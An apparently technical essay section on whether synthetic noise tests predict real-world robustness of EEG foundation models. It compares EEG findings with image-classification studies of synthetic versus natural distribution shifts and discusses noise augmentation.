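### Severities that may not occur in use

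Nobody has measured how often a ward or a home produces noise at −5 dB. *Artificial Neural Network classification of operator workload* offers one way to choose a realistic noise level. It adds white noise to a recording, correlates the result with the original, and compares that correlation with the correlations between recordings from wet and dry electrodes.

If S is the ratio of signal power to noise power, the expected correlation between the noisy and clean signals is √(S/(1 + S)). That gives 0.95 at 10 dB, 0.71 at 0 dB, 0.49 at −5 dB and 0.18 at −15 dB. If a dry electrode's signal had a correlation of 0.9 with the clean signal, the matching signal-to-noise ratio would be about 6 dB, and a test at −5 dB would be far too harsh. For an electrode that has come off completely, even −15 dB may be too lenient.

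Testing several severities partly answers this objection, because users can pick the results that match their own conditions. But they still need to know how common each severity is. Suppose A scores 0.70 under mild noise and 0.60 under severe noise, while B scores 0.74 and 0.50. A loses less accuracy as the noise grows, but B is more accurate on average unless severe noise occurs more than 29% of the time.

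### Faults that combine and vary

Over a night of recording, faults can overlap as the gel dries, the person turns over, and the mains hum comes and goes. Two faults together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a bad contact can shrink the EEG through z-scoring, so that the detector's score for a seizure falls close to the alarm threshold. A little muscle noise, harmless on its own, might then make the detector miss the seizure. One of the 36 perturbations that Mohammadi and Zarei tested combines 60 Hz hum with a notch filter set to 50 Hz.

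Varying noise is also harder to handle than constant noise. *BCI-Walls* (Porr and Muñoz Bohollo, 2023) proposes a minimum signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a change in EEG, which depends on the highest and lowest noise power in the recording. Suppose the noise power drifts between 50 and 150 square microvolts and a brain rhythm adds 60. If the noise stayed at 100, a detector that measures power could average over a longer period until the extra 60 stood out. With drifting noise, averaging for longer may not help, because the noise alone can change by 100.

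Porr and Muñoz Bohollo recorded EEG from the crown of the head (Cz) during eight activities, such as playing a video game and reading aloud. Facial muscles and eye movements strongly affected whether a change in the EEG was detectable.

A test with constant noise is therefore too lenient on systems that have to respond to changes as they happen. It may be too harsh for estimating average accuracy over a day, since a brief fault leaves most of the recording intact. Applying one constant fault at a time does let researchers know what caused a drop in performance. They could keep that advantage by testing each fault alone first and then in pairs.

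### Changes in the brain and in the labels

A synthetic test adds noise to a finished recording without changing the underlying brain activity. In use, movement or drowsiness may worsen the signal and alter brain activity at the same time. For example, a drowsy person's brain rhythms slow down while slow eye movements contaminate the forehead channels. If a model then fails, the cause may be the unfamiliar brain activity, the contamination or both. The synthetic test includes only the contamination, so it is usually too lenient.

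A poor recording can also lead to wrong labels, because experts often label seizures and sleep stages from the EEG itself. In a synthetic test, the labels come from the clean recording, so they keep their original quality.

A test with random noise can also underestimate how well a system will do in use, because real artifacts can reveal which movement a person is making. *Artifacts in EEG-Based BCI Therapies* reports on 17 people with chronic stroke who made six different head, hand and arm movements. The artifacts in their EEG identified the movement significantly better than the brain activity did, whichever features and classifiers the researchers used. *Challenges of neural interfaces for stroke motor rehabilitation* also warns that artifacts can artificially raise the accuracy of movement decoding. Any such gain would be useless to a paralysed patient, because it would come from detecting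 the movement itself instead of the intention behind it.

The best reply to this objection is that the test keeps brain activity fixed to isolate the effect of the signal, which a natural recording can't do. The measured effect therefore stands, but the objection makes it a less reliable forecast of performance in use.

### Systems that repair their input

Many working systems check the signal before they classify it. Autoreject, an automatic cleaning method, learns an amplitude limit for each channel. It interpolates channels that exceed their limit in a given window and rejects the window if too many do. A system might also alert a nurse to fix an electrode, or recalibrate on recent data. A test without any of these steps usually overstates how much signal degradation would hurt performance in use.

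Repair doesn't always help much, however. In *Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering*, Banville, Wood and colleagues (2021) combined Autoreject with several classifiers that used four or six channels. Autoreject helped a little when one or two channels were bad, but generally not when more were. They point out that so few channels probably made the interpolation poor, and that the method has worked well on denser montages. Rejecting windows is also a problem for a seizure alarm, which gives no protection during the windows it skips.

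Repair can also change how the models rank, since it helps some more than others. For example, removing missing channels instead of blanking them helped BrainOmni far more than REVE. The test should therefore include the repair steps the user plans to run.

### Clean recordings that contain noise

Noise in the original recordings makes the test harsher than its stated signal-to-noise ratio suggests. The usual reply is that all models start from the same recordings.

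That reply works only if the models use the same parts of the signal. Širca and colleagues mapped which electrodes contributed most to each model's decisions. On OpenBMI motor imagery, NeuroRVQ, LaBraM and EEGNet relied partly on frontal electrodes, a pattern consistent with eye movements, while REVE and CBraMod did not. If a model's clean score depends partly on eye movements, some of the drop in its score under noise comes from losing that clue. The test then underestimates the model's ability to read brain activity, by an amount that differs between models.

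### Evidence from image recognition

Vision researchers have compared synthetic and natural tests directly, and their results conflict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among models with ordinary training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

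This led them to define effective robustness, the accuracy a model achieves beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the original and shifted tests, and β is the trend among ordinary models. A model on the trend line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is.

Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but models trained on them did not become substantially more robust to the new datasets. Training on far more data was the only approach that helped broadly, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

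Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and compared error rates on them with those on ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on ten times more labelled images | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
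| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

*Error rates in per cent, from Hendrycks and colleagues.*

AugMix trains on random mixtures of simple image changes, and DeepAugment trains on images distorted by a perturbed neural network. The methods rank in almost the same order in both columns, but the size of the benefit differs. Together, the two methods lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain, because the combined model's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs was slightly higher than the standard model's (24.2% versus 23.9%).

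The benefit did not extend to every natural change. A standard model trained on North American photographs of shop fronts had an error rate of 27.2% in North America and 56.7% in France. The best augmentation method lowered the error rate in France only to 55.4%.

The two papers mostly address different questions. Taori and colleagues used ImageNetV2, whose photographs aren't damaged, to test whether resistance to corruption helps with new, ordinary images, and found that it largely doesn't. The blur experiment tested whether resistance to an artificial fault predicts resistance to the same fault in reality, and showed that it does, with qualifications.

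#### Later findings

The choice of corruptions also affects how well a synthetic test predicts losses under natural shifts. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories and measured the losses of 21 models. Losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories.

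Tests that covered more categories of corruption were better predictors of losses on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The average correlation was 0.70 for tests with six corruptions from two categories and 0.76 for tests with one corruption from each of the six categories. Both figures are much higher than the 0.24 on ImageNetV2, possibly because Laugros and colleagues used plain accuracy losses and a different set of models.

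In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Scores under synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.76 with scores in real bad weather and at night. They did not adjust for clean accuracy, so part of this correlation may arise because models that are better overall score higher on both.

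The correlation between synthetic and real conditions varied widely by fault. It was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between changed brightness and real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did. A perturbation's name is therefore a poor guide to which real fault it represents. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks usually don't organise their corruptions by physical cause.

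### How far this carries over to brain signals

The negative result from ImageNetV2 is most relevant to a new hospital with good equipment, where resistance to added noise gives little reason to expect a model to cope with different patients or unfamiliar seizure patterns. The blur result is closer to the case of a failing electrode, and there is some reason to expect it to carry over. Muscle activity and contact noise add a voltage to the brain's signal, so adding noise is the right way to simulate them as long as the amplifier stays within its range, whereas real fog changes an image in more complicated ways.

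The image results may not carry over to EEG, for two reasons. Clean accuracy predicted performance on new photographs very well, but in the Širca study NeuroRVQ and REVE had the highest clean accuracy and lost the most under noise. EEG researchers therefore have no reliable trend line from which to calculate effective robustness. There are also too few models, since with six, a rank correlation between a synthetic and a natural test would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The 30 foundation models in EEG-Arena would be a much better basis for such a study.

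The finding about categories probably carries over too. The 20 conditions in the Širca study include white noise, pink noise, regional noise and missing channels, which may amount to only two categories. BrainOmni's results fit this view, since the model was the most robust under every kind of noise but the least robust when zeros replaced random channels. Testing slow drift, abrupt steps, wrong filters and shifted electrodes would widen coverage more than testing additional noise levels.

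#### The closest evidence from EEG

Banville and colleagues tested the same methods under simulated and natural corruption, but not on foundation models. Their dynamic spatial filter is a small network placed in front of a classifier. For each window of EEG, it calculates new weights for combining the channels, so it can ignore a bad one.

One version of the filter receives only the variance of each channel. Another also receives the covariances, which describe how channels vary together, and sets small weights to zero. In simulated sleep-staging tests with independent white noise, the two versions performed almost identically.

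The team then used 98 home sleep recordings from a four-electrode headband, training on the cleaner ones and testing on the 17 worst. The version with covariances did better, although the two versions had tied in the synthetic test. Banville and colleagues think this is because noise in the home recordings was often correlated between channels, which gave this version information that the simulation lacked.

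This is a small test, and the better version differs in two ways, so the covariances may not explain the whole advantage. Three of the five authors worked at InteraXon, which makes the headband. Still, the result is what the thought experiment suggests would happen when a simulation leaves out the correlation between channels.

### Which claims survive

An inference-only test can show that a model is able to fail in a particular way, as five of six models did under white noise on the High-Gamma movement task. None of the six objections changes that result, and a hospital that expects similar noise has good reason to check its own system.

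A controlled comparison is also still valid if its conditions are stated. Širca and colleagues tested every model on the same people's recordings with the same added noise, so differences in patients or noise samples can't explain why BrainOmni lost less performance than REVE. They compared complete systems, which included different filter settings for BrainOmni.

Researchers can locate a mechanism by changing one thing and keeping the model fixed. Comparing blanked with removed channels in this way showed that much of the performance loss came from the zeros themselves. That result holds even if real electrodes never produce exact zeros.

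The synthetic test doesn't establish how accurate a model will be in use. BrainOmni's average of 0.604 at −5 dB doesn't predict its performance on a hospital ward, where the severity of signal degradation, the patients' activity and the repair steps would all be different.

It doesn't support a general ranking either. No model was the most robust under every perturbation, and Širca and colleagues recommend reporting robustness separately for each type.

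Comparing finished models also cannot identify the architectural cause of a difference, because models such as BrainOmni and REVE differ in many ways.

### Would training on noisy data close the gap?

Širca and colleagues trained only on clean data and left this question open. An obvious remedy is noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training examples. It could also change the ranking, because the models whose performance drops most under noise have the most room to improve.

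Results from Banville and colleagues show why success in a simulation would not establish robustness in real use. The strongest simulated noise lowered neural networks' accuracy in detecting abnormal EEG by at least 34.6% without noise augmentation during training, but by only 5.3% to 10.5% with it. However, the training and test noise were generated in nearly the same way, so these figures may overstate robustness to other faults.

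On the home recordings, augmentation lowered the plain network's average accuracy. It helped only when combined with the spatial filter. Together, they raised median balanced accuracy to 65.0%, from 58.4% for the plain network without augmentation. The plain network combines channels with fixed weights, so it may have had no good way to ignore a bad channel even after training on many examples.

Foundation models might respond differently, since attention lets them adjust the weight of each patch to the input. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning each model with one family of noise, then evaluating it on another family and on naturally poor recordings. They would also need to check that accuracy on clean recordings didn't fall. The experiment would take little computing time for EEGNet, but BrainOmni takes about 120 times as much to train.
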